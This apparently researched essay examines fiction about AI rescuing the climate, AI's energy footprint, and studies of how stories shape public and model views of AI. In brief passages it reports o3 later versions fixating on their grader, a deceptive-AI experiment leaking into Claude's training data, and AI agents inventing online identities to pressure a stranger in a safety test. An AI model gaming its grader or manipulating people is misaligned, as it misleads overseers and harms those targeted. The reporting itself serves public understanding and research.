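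This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of fiction. The invented documents included science fiction passages and film plots, but also research papers, news articles and textbook chapters, and the filter removed sober discussion of AI as well as stories about villainous AI. The multiple-choice test measured a model's predictions of what an AI would do, which may not predict what the model does when given tools and a real task. Building these models is expensive, so the team couldn't repeat each run to see how much the results vary by chance. They also didn't use the kind of reinforcement learning that made o3 focus so much on its grader.

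Some people at AI companies take seriously the idea that fiction about AI could influence real models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in a January 2026 essay that stories of AI rebellion in the training text might shape what models expect of themselves. Anthropic's document describing Claude's intended character says that Claude isn't the robot of science fiction and needn't see itself as one. In 2025 the company reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 had started referring to Jones Foods, a chicken company that researchers had made up for an experiment on deceptive AI. Transcripts of the experiment had gone online and become part of the model's training data.

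Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of o3 focused more on the grader. Science fiction can't explain this change, because all the versions were trained on the same novels before reinforcement learning began, and the change came from the reinforcement learning. A company that wants better-behaved models would learn more from examining what it rewards in training than from studying novels like Chuck Wendig's.

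An individual novelist has little reason to feel guilty. The 2026 study's documents about AI behaving badly came to about 5.5 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models read. A novel is roughly 130,000 tokens, so this is equivalent to more than 40,000 novels, far more text than all the works in this report combined.

The results are more useful to anyone who wants to write a story in which the AI behaves well. The documents that worked best often showed an AI that considers the bad option, sees its appeal and rejects it. Rescue stories contain hardly any scenes like that. The storyworker in *After World* comes closest when it turns against the plan to get rid of Sen, but it has to disobey its instructions to do so, and it isn't clear how it would have scored on Tice and colleagues' test.

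## Stories and forecasts in which machine rescue works, and how they compare

James Lovelock, the British scientist whose Gaia theory gave GAIA in *Horizon Zero Dawn* its name, predicted in *Novacene* (2019) that machines far cleverer than people would soon take over. He thought nobody would need to teach them to look after the Earth. They would keep the climate fit to live in because they would have to live in it too.

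### Lovelock's cyborgs

Lovelock called these machines cyborgs, although they would contain no flesh. They would design and build themselves, starting from AI systems that people have already made. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (Nautilus, 2020), an extract from the book, he expected them to become "thousands then millions of times more intelligent than us" and told readers not to be afraid.

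Lovelock's argument starts with the sun, which is very slowly getting hotter. He believed that living things have kept the Earth habitable by taking carbon dioxide out of the air and evaporating water. NZ Herald reports his example of a conifer that cools itself on a hot day by evaporating water, which a nearby slate roof can't do. Machines need to stay cool too, and Lovelock told an interviewer in Science Focus' *James Lovelock* that self-interest would therefore make the cyborgs help keep the Earth from overheating.

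(Computer chips work perfectly well at 80°C, so machines might seem to have plenty of room. Lovelock's answer was that a planet with oceans couldn't stay that hot. Warm seas fill the air with water vapour, which traps more heat, and past a certain point the warming feeds itself.)

Lovelock's argument does not require the machines to be kind. A machine with almost any objective, like the one ordered to lower carbon dioxide, has a reason to keep itself running, and therefore to want a planet on which its hardware works. Lovelock used this reasoning, which usually makes people nervous about AI, to predict peace between machines and humans.

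The treaty protects trees much better than it protects people. Forests and marine algae cool the planet, while people cut down the forests and burn coal. Lovelock told Science Focus that the human contribution is "more on the intelligence level than the metabolic level", but his cyborgs would already have far more intelligence than they needed. A machine that wanted to protect the forests to stay cool might well reason like BK-1, the pollution robot in *Casshan*.

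Lovelock seems to have partly noticed this. He wrote that the cyborgs will need the organic world "initially, at least", and later in the same extract he imagines them exhibiting collections of live humans, much as Londoners look at plants in Kew Gardens. He suggested that people should perhaps get used to the idea of being pets, and thought they might even be happier. But a botanic garden needs only a few specimens of each species, and Lantz's paperclip AI also helped its owners for as long as it needed them.

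Farmers also need a cooler Earth than machines do. A computer that could survive in a desert would hardly be affected by another three degrees of warming, but that much warming would ruin harvests across much of the world. Lovelock's argument gives machines a reason to prevent the Earth from becoming as hot as Venus, but much less reason to deal with the climate change that people are worried about now.

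### Betting on AI

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, expressed a similar hope for more pessimistic reasons. An interviewer asked him in 2024 whether the world could meet AI's demand for energy and still keep up with its climate goals. According to ITPro, he replied that people will miss the goals anyway because "we're not organized to do it", and added, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, pointed out that Schmidt has a large financial stake in the companies building AI.

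According to Fortune (2026), Schmidt has since co-founded Bolt, a company to supply data centres with electricity. It will start with gas-fired power in West Texas and add renewables, and he hopes it will eventually develop nuclear power there.

Other company leaders have been more optimistic. Brandt and Lesser (2023), then the sustainability chief of Google and the global chair of Boston Consulting Group, wrote that good policy on AI might be one of the most effective climate measures available. Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026) collects more specific hopes. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wonders whether AI might deliver a perfect battery. Dario Amodei of Anthropic mentions carbon removal, clean energy and lab-grown meat, and the investor Reid Hoffman mentions fusion. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, thinks AI could improve the science of cooling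 the Earth with particles in the stratosphere, a form of geoengineering.

The latest of these statements is also the vaguest. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, told Ezra Klein of The New York Times that the world would be using a lot more fossil fuel in four or five years. He said anyone who wants a sustainable future should "lean into AI". He listed solar, nuclear, fusion and hydro as candidates for providing that future, but didn't say which one would. Two months earlier, in Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), he had complained that "science fiction" about AI, by which he meant stories of doom, was influencing policy in Washington. His own forecast, in which fossil fuel use rises until an unnamed invention reverses the trend, also needs more facts, though Jacobin fairly concedes that nobody can fully describe a technology that doesn't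 exist yet.

These hopes have a better argument behind them than the ones Huang and Schmidt gave. In the example of ten equal countries, cutting emissions cost a country 3 units and returned only 1, so every government waited for the others. If an invention brings the cost below 1 unit, each country gains by acting alone, without a treaty or a climate dictator like Solomon. An AI that designs a better battery also doesn't have to be in charge of anything, and people can test the battery before they mass-produce it. Hardly any of the novelists consider this kind of rescue, probably because it offers little suspense.

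### Electricity used and emissions saved

The most widely used figures on data centres' electricity use come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the summary of a 2026 IEA report, puts that use at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, slightly more than France's. The agency expects it to reach 950 in 2030, about 3 percent of world demand, and expects consumption at centres built for AI to triple. By November it had raised the 2030 figure to roughly 1,000, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026) reports the agency's corresponding emissions forecast.

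The IEA's *AI and climate change* (2025) puts these emissions at about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, only half a percent of the world's emissions from burning fuel. In a later report, the agency projects that they will reach around 350 million tonnes in 2035. Data centres are still one of the few sectors whose emissions it expects to grow up to 2030. Some of the growth will be hard to undo because gas plants usually last for decades, and the agency estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of gas power could be running on data-centre sites by 2030, mostly in the United States.

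However, the agency estimated in 2025 that wide use of existing AI tools could cut emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035. These tools find methane leaks, plan better routes for vehicles and adjust the heating in large buildings. A quarter of that saving would be enough to offset all emissions from data centres. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) puts the full saving at about 5 percent of energy-related emissions and quotes the agency's conclusion that this is "far smaller than what is needed to address climate change".

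The most optimistic careful estimate comes from a peer-reviewed article by the economist Nicholas Stern's team. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much faster low-carbon products would spread with AI's help in three sectors that together cause nearly half of global emissions.

| Sector | What AI is supposed to change by 2035 | Saving (billion tonnes a year) |
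|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Wind and solar farms deliver up to 20% more of their capacity | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Substitutes rise from 8–14% of the market to 18–50% | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars | People share more journeys and buy more electric cars | 0.5–0.6 |
| Total | | 3.2–5.4 |

The team expects data centres to offset some of these savings by emitting between 0.4 and 1.6 billion tonnes. Even with the smallest savings and the highest data-centre emissions, the net reduction would be 1.6 billion tonnes a year, about as much as Russia emits from fossil fuels.

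More than half of the highest total comes from what people eat. AI may well find a protein that tastes like beef and costs no more, but substitutes would then have to replace up to half of the world's meat and dairy within about ten years. The team also left out anything AI does for polluting industries, such as helping oil companies find oil, and rebound effects, in which a saving leads people to consume more. The IEA's example of a rebound effect is people switching from trains to self-driving cars. On the other hand, the team counted only a few kinds of discovery, such as better-tasting proteins and cheaper batteries, and the agency counted no breakthroughs, though one such as cheap fusion power could outweigh everything in the table.

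Environmental groups are much more skeptical. CAAD's *Big Tech's AI Climate Hoax* presents a report by the analyst Ketan Joshi, who checked 154 claims about AI's climate benefits, made by companies and by bodies such as the IEA. Only 26 percent cited a published academic paper, and 36 percent cited nothing. The groups call the other 74 percent "unproven", which overstates the finding, since a company can measure its savings correctly without publishing them in a journal. More damagingly, Joshi found no example of a consumer chatbot such as ChatGPT producing a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions.

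One of the campaigners, Michael Khoo, adds that companies lump older kinds of AI together with generative AI. This weakens the comparison between savings and data centres. A program that spots methane leaks or manages a building's heating can be quite small, so people could have many of the savings without most of the new data centres. The breakthroughs, however, may well need the largest models.

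Schmidt gave up on the climate goals because people aren't organised enough to meet them, but the savings from AI that he is betting on also have to be organised. The IEA found "no momentum" that would ensure wide use of these tools. Companies lack the data and the skilled staff, and regulations are sometimes a barrier. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that electricity demand from AI-focused data centres jumped 50 percent in 2025, while energy companies were still struggling to adopt the tools.

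### Transcendence

Fiction contains few rescues that simply work. In Wally Pfister's film *Transcendence* (2014), one does work, and people destroy it.

In the film *Transcendence* (2014), Will Caster, an AI researcher, is dying after an anti-technology terrorist shot him with a radioactive bullet. His wife, Evelyn, who hopes that AI will heal the planet, copies his mind into a computer and connects it to the internet. The new Will makes a fortune on the stock market, builds a laboratory under a desert town and invents microscopic robots that can repair almost anything. The robots give a blind man his sight, but they also link everyone they heal to Will, who can speak through these people and move their bodies. When the robots start to spread in the rain, government agents join forces with the terrorists. Evelyn, now frightened too, agrees to carry a computer virus to Will, and he accepts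 it knowingly, at her request. Shortly before they die, he shows her that the robots have been cleaning the water and regrowing the forests, as she had always wanted. They die together, and computers stop working all over the world.

Readers of Chuck Wendig's *Wanderers* trust Black Swan before they find out about the plague, while Pfister's audience fears Will for an hour before finding out that he meant well. Neither machine's behaviour reveals its motives in advance. The people who kill Will are wrong about him, but he gave them no good way to know that. He monitored his wife's hormones, used his patients as puppets, and put his robots into the rain without asking anyone.

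The cure also does great harm. The film opens five years later in a city without electricity, where a shopkeeper uses a keyboard to prop open a door. The blackout must have killed a great many people in hospitals alone. In the last scene, a drop of water in the Casters' garden still contains working robots, so the rescue may be continuing without anyone in charge.

### WALL-E

In Andrew Stanton's animated film *WALL-E* (2008), the company Buy n Large has sold people so many things that rubbish covers the Earth. It sends its customers on a five-year space cruise while robots clean up. The robots fail, so the head of the company secretly orders the ships' autopilots to take control and never return. When people later want to go home, one autopilot tries to stop them.

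Seven hundred years later, the passengers of one ship float in chairs, staring at screens, and can barely walk. On Earth a single robot, WALL-E, is still stacking rubbish when he finds a plant. The plant proves Earth can support life again, so the autopilot tries to get rid of it. The ship's captain struggles to his feet and switches the autopilot to manual.

The autopilot is following an order that made sense when it was given, because the air was poisonous, and nobody told it to check whether this was still true. WALL-E is also following an order that is seven centuries old, so obedience doesn't separate the hero from the villain. The passengers have lost control partly by transfer, since the company gave control of their ship to the autopilot without telling them, and partly by dependence. As at Britannicus Base, the override works the whole time, but the captain starts wanting to use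 it only after he has asked the computer what farming and dancing are.

### "Emergency Skin"

In N. K. Jemisin's novelette "Emergency Skin" (2019), an AI that speaks inside a soldier's head is repeatedly wrong about the Earth. The soldier comes from a distant colony whose founders abandoned the planet centuries ago because they thought it was beyond saving, taking only the people they considered worth saving. The colony's rulers now need a supply of human cells to stay young, and the soldier has to fetch it from Earth, which the AI tells him is dead.

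He finds clean air, busy cities and friendly people, who give him the cells because he asks. They explain that the planet began to recover once the founders had left. The people who stayed already had most of the technology they needed, but they had lacked a decision to look after everybody, which the rich and powerful had always blocked. The AI has an excuse for each thing the soldier sees, and the excuses get sillier. He eventually stops believing the AI and goes home to start a revolution.

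Jemisin lets the most wasteful people leave in spaceships, which is kinder than how Thomas Grey proposed to get rid of them. But this removes the hardest part of the problem, because real elites stay and go on owning the power stations. The ten countries waiting for one another to cut emissions might also keep waiting even if their richest citizens left. Jemisin's story depends on a political agreement that she doesn't describe in much detail, but it uses existing technology, while Huang's forecast depends on an invention he can't name.

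### Utopian, dystopian and cautionary framing

Besides cautionary stories like Weaver's and dystopian ones like Nugent's, there are utopian stories, in which the rescue works. The three kinds also differ in when they begin, who makes the decisions and how the audience is meant to respond.

| | When does the story begin? | Does the rescue work? | Who decides? | What should the audience do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
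| Utopian (*Novacene*) | During the rescue or after it | Yes | The machines, or everybody together | Welcome the change or help it along |
| Dystopian (*The Sentient Ones*) | Long after people lost control | Often for the planet, seldom for the people | Whoever is already in power | Recognise the bad order and resist it |
| Cautionary (*Artificial Wisdom*) | Shortly before the choice | Only at a terrible price, if at all | People who could still say no | Choose differently |

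An author can sometimes change a story's framing by starting it at a different date. *Artificial Wisdom* is cautionary because it begins before the election, while its sequel begins five years into Solomon's rule and is much closer to a dystopia. If Lovelock had set his book a few centuries later, when live humans are on display, few readers would call it optimistic.

Stanton, Jemisin and Pfister all mix the framings. Stanton's *WALL-E* begins as a dystopia and ends with people planting crops. Jemisin sends a loyal citizen of a dystopia to visit a utopia, and lets the dystopia's AI describe it. Pfister's *Transcendence* looks like a cautionary story, but viewers can disagree about whether the mistake was to build Will, to destroy him, or to let things reach the point where nobody could tell.

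### Waiting for the machine

Some critics think the promise of machine rescue distracts people from ordinary climate policy, such as taxing carbon and replacing coal plants. They mostly direct this criticism at companies. Jill McArdle of Beyond Fossil Fuels, quoted by CAAD, accuses the companies of writing themselves "a blank cheque to pollute". Jacobin connects Huang's optimism with economists' older habit of relying on future technology. In 2013 William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel Prize, assumed in a climate model that a "backstop technology" would one day replace all fossil fuels. More recent models assume that carbon removal will grow about a thousandfold within a few decades. In each case, somebody can put off an unpopular measure by counting on a future invention.

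The energy figures suggest that data centres' own emissions are fairly small. At today's rate, the world takes less than four days to emit what the IEA expects from data centres in the whole of 2035. The much greater danger is that people wait for the machine's invention before they cut the other 99 percent of emissions. They will have lost some time even if the invention arrives, and if it doesn't, the carbon dioxide they emitted while waiting will stay in the air for centuries.

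The same criticism applies to fiction. A utopian story may encourage people to wait, while dystopian and cautionary stories may lead them to fear the wrong thing, such as Solomon instead of a coal plant. Megan Condis made a version of this complaint about *Horizon Zero Dawn*, saying that killer robots had pushed climate change into the background.

Optimists reply that AI and climate policy don't compete. In Heatmap's *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026), an investor urges people in climate technology to stop worrying about AI and embrace it. Stern and colleagues make the case more carefully, because they don't expect markets to deliver the savings in their table. They want governments to pay for research, steer AI towards public goods and encourage data centres to run on renewable energy, so a politician who believed their estimate would have more climate policy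 to pass.

Novelists and film-makers can reply that many of their stories argue for ordinary policy. Jemisin's is almost entirely such an argument. The passengers in Stanton's *WALL-E* have to go home and learn to farm, and Weaver wrote about a climate dictator because he feared what people might accept after governments had failed for long enough. The charge of distraction applies best to stories in which only the machine can prevent disaster, and Huang's forecast fits that description better than *WALL-E* does.

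Even if the world misses its target of 1.5 degrees, 2 degrees of warming is less harmful than 3, and avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions does as much good as it would if the world met the target. So Schmidt may be right that the world was going to miss its climate goals anyway, but that wouldn't support his presumable conclusion that there is nothing to be distracted from.

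## Whether such stories change what people think about AI

Jensen Huang complained that science fiction about AI was influencing policy in Washington, and Megan Condis complained that the killer robots in *Horizon Zero Dawn* had pushed climate change into the background. Both assume that stories change what people believe, or at least what they pay attention to. People who say this often treat three separate claims as one, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

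The weakest claim is that people know about AI from fiction, which researchers can check by asking people where they have come across AI. A stronger claim is that people who watch or read a lot of science fiction hold different views about AI from people who don't. Checking that requires measuring both the habit and the views in the same people. Even if the two are correlated, the fiction may not have caused the views. Nervous people may enjoy frightening films, and people who love gadgets may both watch more science fiction and have more opinions about robots.

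The strongest claim is that the fiction causes people's views about AI. Testing it requires an experiment that randomly assigns who gets the story and, ideally, questions participants again weeks later to see whether the effect lasted. Tice and colleagues were able to build four language models and train each on different text. Researchers can't control everything people read and watch as they grow up, so they usually give a single film or story to adults who have been hearing about robots since childhood.

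### Who has heard of the uprising

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in Britain for *Scary Robots* (2019). Those who had heard of AI saw eight statements, four hopeful and four fearful, drawn from common stories about intelligent machines.

| AI might... | Had heard this | Were concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| make us over-reliant on machines and replace people in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 51% | 35% |
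| make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| strengthen our military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| please us so well that we prefer it to other people | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| improve medicine so much that we could live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| make us more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

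More people had heard that we might come to rely too much on machines than that computers might overpower us, and more people worried about it. But the statement about reliance also mentioned jobs, and many people were probably thinking of those, so the result may not mean that the British were more afraid of losing control by depending on machines than of having it taken from them.

The table doesn't show that people got these ideas from fiction, because Cave and colleagues asked whether they had met each idea "in the media or in conversation", which could mean a film, the news or a chat with a friend. When people answered in their own words, only 14 mentioned fiction. Six of them named Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, and two named *The Terminator*. But a quarter of those who described AI mentioned robots, and films may be partly responsible, since most AI has no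 body.

*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a July 2019 survey of 10,005 people in Australia, Canada, the United States, South Korea, France, Brazil, India and Nigeria. Forty percent said they had learned about AI from films or television shows, nearly as many as named social media (45 percent) or television reports and commentary (42 percent). Only 13 percent had learned about it by using a product that contained it. One American wrote that "It ALWAYS ends badly" in science fiction, and wondered whether anyone else watched or read it.

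So fiction was a common source before chatbots arrived, but it was one of several, and people in different countries came away with very different feelings. When Kelley and colleagues asked what emotions AI brought to mind, 33 percent of Canadians said something worried, compared with 11 percent of Nigerians and 9 percent of Indians. Hollywood films reach all three countries, so they can't explain much of that difference. (The online panels in India and Nigeria lean towards city dwellers, and Indian panels are known for agreeable answers, so the true gap may be smaller.)

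Fiction seems much more important in *Envisioning AI futures* (2026), for which Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. None studied science or engineering. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without prompting. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight then mentioned it anyway. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Another feared a future of sitting at home all day "like in WALL-E".

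In Britain, 14 people out of about a thousand mentioned fiction, compared with 50 out of 60 in Budapest, probably because the researchers asked different questions. Cave and colleagues wanted a short description of AI, while Vicsek and Pinter spent up to an hour asking students to imagine wonderful and terrible futures. People can describe AI as a clever computer program without thinking of films, but films are an obvious source of ideas when they have to describe how civilisation ends.

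### What heavy viewers think

Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, studied views on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. In their 2018 study, which they describe in an article for the political science website Good Authority, they gave 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and series and asked which ones they had seen. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons.

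This is evidence that heavy viewers hold different views, at least about weapons, but it can't show that the films changed anyone's mind. Other researchers found no such pattern for AI in general.

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later, measuring their support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4. How much science fiction people watched barely predicted how their support changed. But people who followed technology news nearly every day ended up about 0.3 points more supportive than people who rarely did, after the researchers adjusted for initial support.

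Questioning the same people twice is an improvement, because someone who is nervous about everything would already have given nervous answers in March. But it can only detect changes between March and autumn. A man who saw *The Terminator* at twelve and has distrusted computers ever since would have given the same answers both times, so comparing them wouldn't show the film's effect on him.

Brewer and colleagues also found that the link between watching science fiction and supporting AI depended on how often people followed technology news and talked about technology. Their coefficients imply that each step up a four-step scale of science fiction viewing went with about 0.2 points more support for AI among people who followed technology news nearly every day but seldom talked about technology, and about 0.25 points less among people who talked about it nearly every day but seldom followed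 the news. News about AI was mostly favourable in 2020, so perhaps people who followed it thought of the helpful robots in science fiction, while people who talked with friends thought of the ones that kill. These combinations add less than 1 percent to what the model explains, so little can be concluded from them. But they suggest one reason why researchers who look for a single effect of science fiction often find none.

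### What happens when researchers hand out the stories

Carpenter and Young's survey also contained an experiment. Half of the respondents answered the questions about films first, so that killer robots would be fresh in their minds when they answered the questions about the weapons. They also varied whether the questions called the weapons "killer robots". Neither change increased opposition to the weapons overall, but asking about films first did increase it among the keenest science fiction fans.

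Carpenter had found much the same in earlier work, and concluded that campaigners for a ban are "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it". That seems right about the label, but the pair's larger suggestion, that films about evil AI have no measurable effect outside a small group of fans, is harder to accept. With about 500 people in each half of the survey, they would probably have noticed anything more than a small effect of the reminder. But reminding people of *The Terminator* doesn't measure any effect that seeing it had on them years ago. The pair also took all their measurements in one sitting, so they couldn't say how long the fans' reaction lasted.

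In a 2021 experiment, Bingaman and colleagues showed people pictures of AI with short pieces of text. According to a summary by Brewer and colleagues, several of whom worked on both studies, people supported AI most after seeing a harmless robot helper with text about social progress, and least after seeing a menacing film character with text about a technology running out of control. The pictures and text strengthened each other's effects, which suggests that a film villain damages AI's reputation most when a respectable source gives the same warning.

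In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues had 29 students watch the whole of *Robot & Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief befriends the robot that looks after him. Another 27 watched a comedy about a man who says he has built a time machine. The students who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of what humanlike robots are. Students with a clearer idea felt more connected to such robots, and those who felt more connected were more willing to buy or use one. The results held two weeks later.

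But the study had only 56 participants, so it could reliably detect only a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation. That would lift an average student in a class of 100 from 50th from the bottom to about 77th, and few stories have an effect that large. Participants were randomly assigned only to a film, so the later links in the chain, from understanding to buying, might have other causes. *Robot & Frank* is also about a kind machine, so the study is weak evidence of how BK-1 or Colossus might affect an audience.

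Researchers know more about climate fiction, which matters here because most rescue stories are also climate stories. *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?*, by the literary scholar Schneider-Mayerson, describes three studies of readers. For the earliest, Schneider-Mayerson (2018) surveyed 161 people who had read at least one of 19 climate novels. The novels had helped them imagine different futures. But their readers were younger, more liberal and already more worried about the climate than people who hadn't read them, so an author who hopes to convert sceptics this way will mostly not reach them.

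Schneider-Mayerson then ran an experiment with researchers at Yale, described in Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test of the Effects of Reading*. The participants were Americans already "Concerned" or "Cautious" about global warming. Some read a dystopian story by Paolo Bacigalupi about drought, others a realistic story by Helen Simpson about people who avoid thinking about the climate, and the rest an unrelated story by David Foster Wallace. Both climate stories made readers more worried and more inclined to expect droughts, poverty and refugees. The effects were small to medium, which by the usual convention would move an average reader from the 50th percentile to between the 58th and 69th. A month later the difference was no longer statistically significant.

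Television may do slightly better. *Climate Fiction, Real Impact* reports a randomised trial of a climate change episode of *Madam Secretary*, an American drama about a secretary of state. The 1,014 participants answered questions before the episode, straight afterwards, and again three to five and seven to ten days later. Watching the episode made people more supportive of climate action. The effect shrank over time but was often still there at the last check. *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations* (2024), a British experiment with 1,085 adults, measured donations to charity, which are harder to fake than opinions.

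These results suggest that one story has a modest effect that wears off within weeks unless something else reinforces it. Schneider-Mayerson argues that a novel, or a steady supply of stories, should have a larger effect than one short story. That is plausible, and advertisers rely on repetition, but none of these experiments tested it.

A story can also have an effect that its author didn't want. Schneider-Mayerson's third study looked at readers of Bacigalupi's novel *The Water Knife*, in which drought drives refugees across the American Southwest. The gap between rich and poor in the book troubled some readers, but just as many felt grateful for their own comfortable lives. A cashier in Pennsylvania who described himself as "very liberal" feared what people without clean water might do to him to get some. Bacigalupi had meant readers to sympathise with the refugees. Chuck Wendig took a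 similar risk in *Wanderers*, since a reader could finish the book feeling that there really are too many people.

Dystopian stories may affect people's politics as well as their beliefs about the world. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, two political scientists gave people scenes from popular dystopias in which young heroes fight a tyrannical state. Afterwards the participants were more willing to say that radical, and especially violent, political action can be justified, but their trust in government didn't fall. Stories about resistance to a machine ruler like Solomon might have a similar effect, although readers may not react to a tyrannical computer as they do to a tyrannical government.

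None of the experiments described here tested a rescue story. Bingaman and colleagues came closest by using a picture of Ultron, the villain of an Avengers film. Ultron fits the definition because his inventor built him to protect the Earth and he decided to exterminate humanity instead, but the picture contains none of that plot.

A proper test would need at least four versions of one story. In the first, a machine takes over to stop climate change. In the second, a human emergency government does exactly the same things. In the third, the machine takes over for a reason unrelated to the climate. The fourth has neither the machine nor the climate crisis. Researchers could then separate what readers learn about AI from what they learn about the climate, and see whether the combination has an effect that neither has alone. They would have to ask about both subjects, because a story might make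 people both more afraid of AI and less willing to support strict climate policy. They would also have to question everyone again after a month.

### Do the stories mislead people?

In 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, published a report on AI narratives that Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal helped to write. Kelley and colleagues quote its statement that popular stories in English-speaking countries have "a tendency towards utopian or dystopian extremes". The report warned that inaccurate stories could affect research and regulation, and Cave and colleagues give examples in *Scary Robots*. Exaggerated fear might keep a good diagnostic system out of hospitals, and exaggerated hope might lead people to trust a bad one. Someone who pictures AI as a robot with a gun may not notice a computer program that treats people unfairly.

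In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three experiments with 10,800 people to test whether worry about far-off catastrophes distracts people from the harm AI does now, as critics often claim. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or praised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which worried them much more in any case. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks doesn't automatically come "at the expense of alertness to present problems". The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes the study's design and results.

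So the simple version of the distraction argument is probably wrong, at least for headlines. Institutions could still be distracted, because people can worry about two things at once more easily than a parliament can debate both or a newspaper can lead with both. Hoes and Gilardi measured people's concern, not how institutions spend their time. They also used news, and nobody knows whether a frightening two-hour film would have a different effect from a headline.

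The opposite view is that stories help people think about something new before it arrives. The essay *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact* gives examples such as *Blade Runner*, which makes audiences ask what it is to be human. Stories can also help people think about control over AI. It is hard to care about a sentence like "A system may pursue its specified objective to the exclusion of other values", but most people can follow a story about a broom that won't stop fetching water. Commentators also use novels to make a risk vivid, as Hewitt did with *Carbon Zero*.

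The Hungarian students mostly read science fiction in this way. Of the 60, only six called it completely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic. The rest thought it exaggerated problems that were partly real, including the loss of human control and dependence on machines. A few reacted against the gloom and became more hopeful about AI.

But Vicsek and Pinter found two subtler problems. The students could describe an AI disaster fluently and in detail, but their good futures went little further than better hospitals, more security and a robot to wash the dishes. Even students who didn't watch science fiction knew takeover plots, while only a few students mentioned a hopeful film, probably because a happy society offers little drama, so film-makers seldom show one. Vicsek and Pinter call this an imagination gap and worry that people who can't picture a good future won't be able to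 demand one. One student similarly said that without positive utopias, people will go on adapting to whatever the technology turns out to be. Rescue stories don't help much, since even the utopian ones, like Lovelock's, tend to leave people with little to do.

The other problem is that the students thought the disasters they had seen in films were far off, usually 100 to 200 years away. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that some people may dismiss a real danger because it resembles a film. In that case, the stories would make people less worried about losing control of AI than they should be. For example, in the AI Security Institute's test, AI agents invented online identities to pressure a stranger, which would look far-fetched in a thriller. Someone who associates such behaviour with *The Terminator* might not take the report of that test seriously.

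Sceptics about AI risk tend to blame science fiction for public fear of AI. But people who think loss of control is a serious possibility have more reason to be annoyed by stories about killer robots, because they often have to start by explaining that they don't mean what happens in the films.

Rescue stories should bother researchers less than *The Terminator* does. The machine that starves people to lower carbon dioxide acts on its order rather than out of hatred, which is much closer to what researchers worry about. A reader could learn something true about objectives from it, but might equally well learn that environmentalists are dangerous or that computers are evil. The cashier who read *The Water Knife* shows how little control an author has over what readers learn.

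### What worries people in 2026

Americans became more worried about AI quite suddenly. In December 2022, 38 percent told the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, that they were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use. By August 2023 it was 52 percent, and in 2025 it was still 50 percent.

Fiction is a poor explanation for a jump of 14 points in eight months. Suppose a fifth of all adults see a hit film, it convinces five of every 100 viewers that AI is worrying, and the effect never fades. The film would raise national concern by one point, so it would take 14 such films in eight months to produce the rise. During those same months, news about AI multiplied after ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022, and in May 2023 hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a statement comparing the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

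Fiction may still help explain why 38 percent were already concerned, and why the warnings made sense to people so quickly. A public that had never heard of a rogue computer might have found the statement baffling. Bingaman and colleagues found that menacing pictures and menacing text strengthen each other, which fits this idea. But it is very hard to test, because almost everyone has grown up with these films.

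People's worries about AI also don't seem to come mainly from films. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about human extinction had the least, in every demographic group. If films were the main source of concern, the message closest to a film plot would probably not have come last. But a message can worry people without mobilising them. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to connect extinction with their own lives.

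British surveys have had similar results. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports a King's College London survey in which two thirds of people wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development. One in five expected AI to lead to civil unrest. The worry behind this seems to be unemployment, though the expectation could come from a novel. More than half of respondents supported a tax on companies that replace workers with AI. In *More fear than hope*, Simperl (2026) told a computing conference that the public follows AI far less closely than specialists do, and that the messages reaching people are mostly about its risks.

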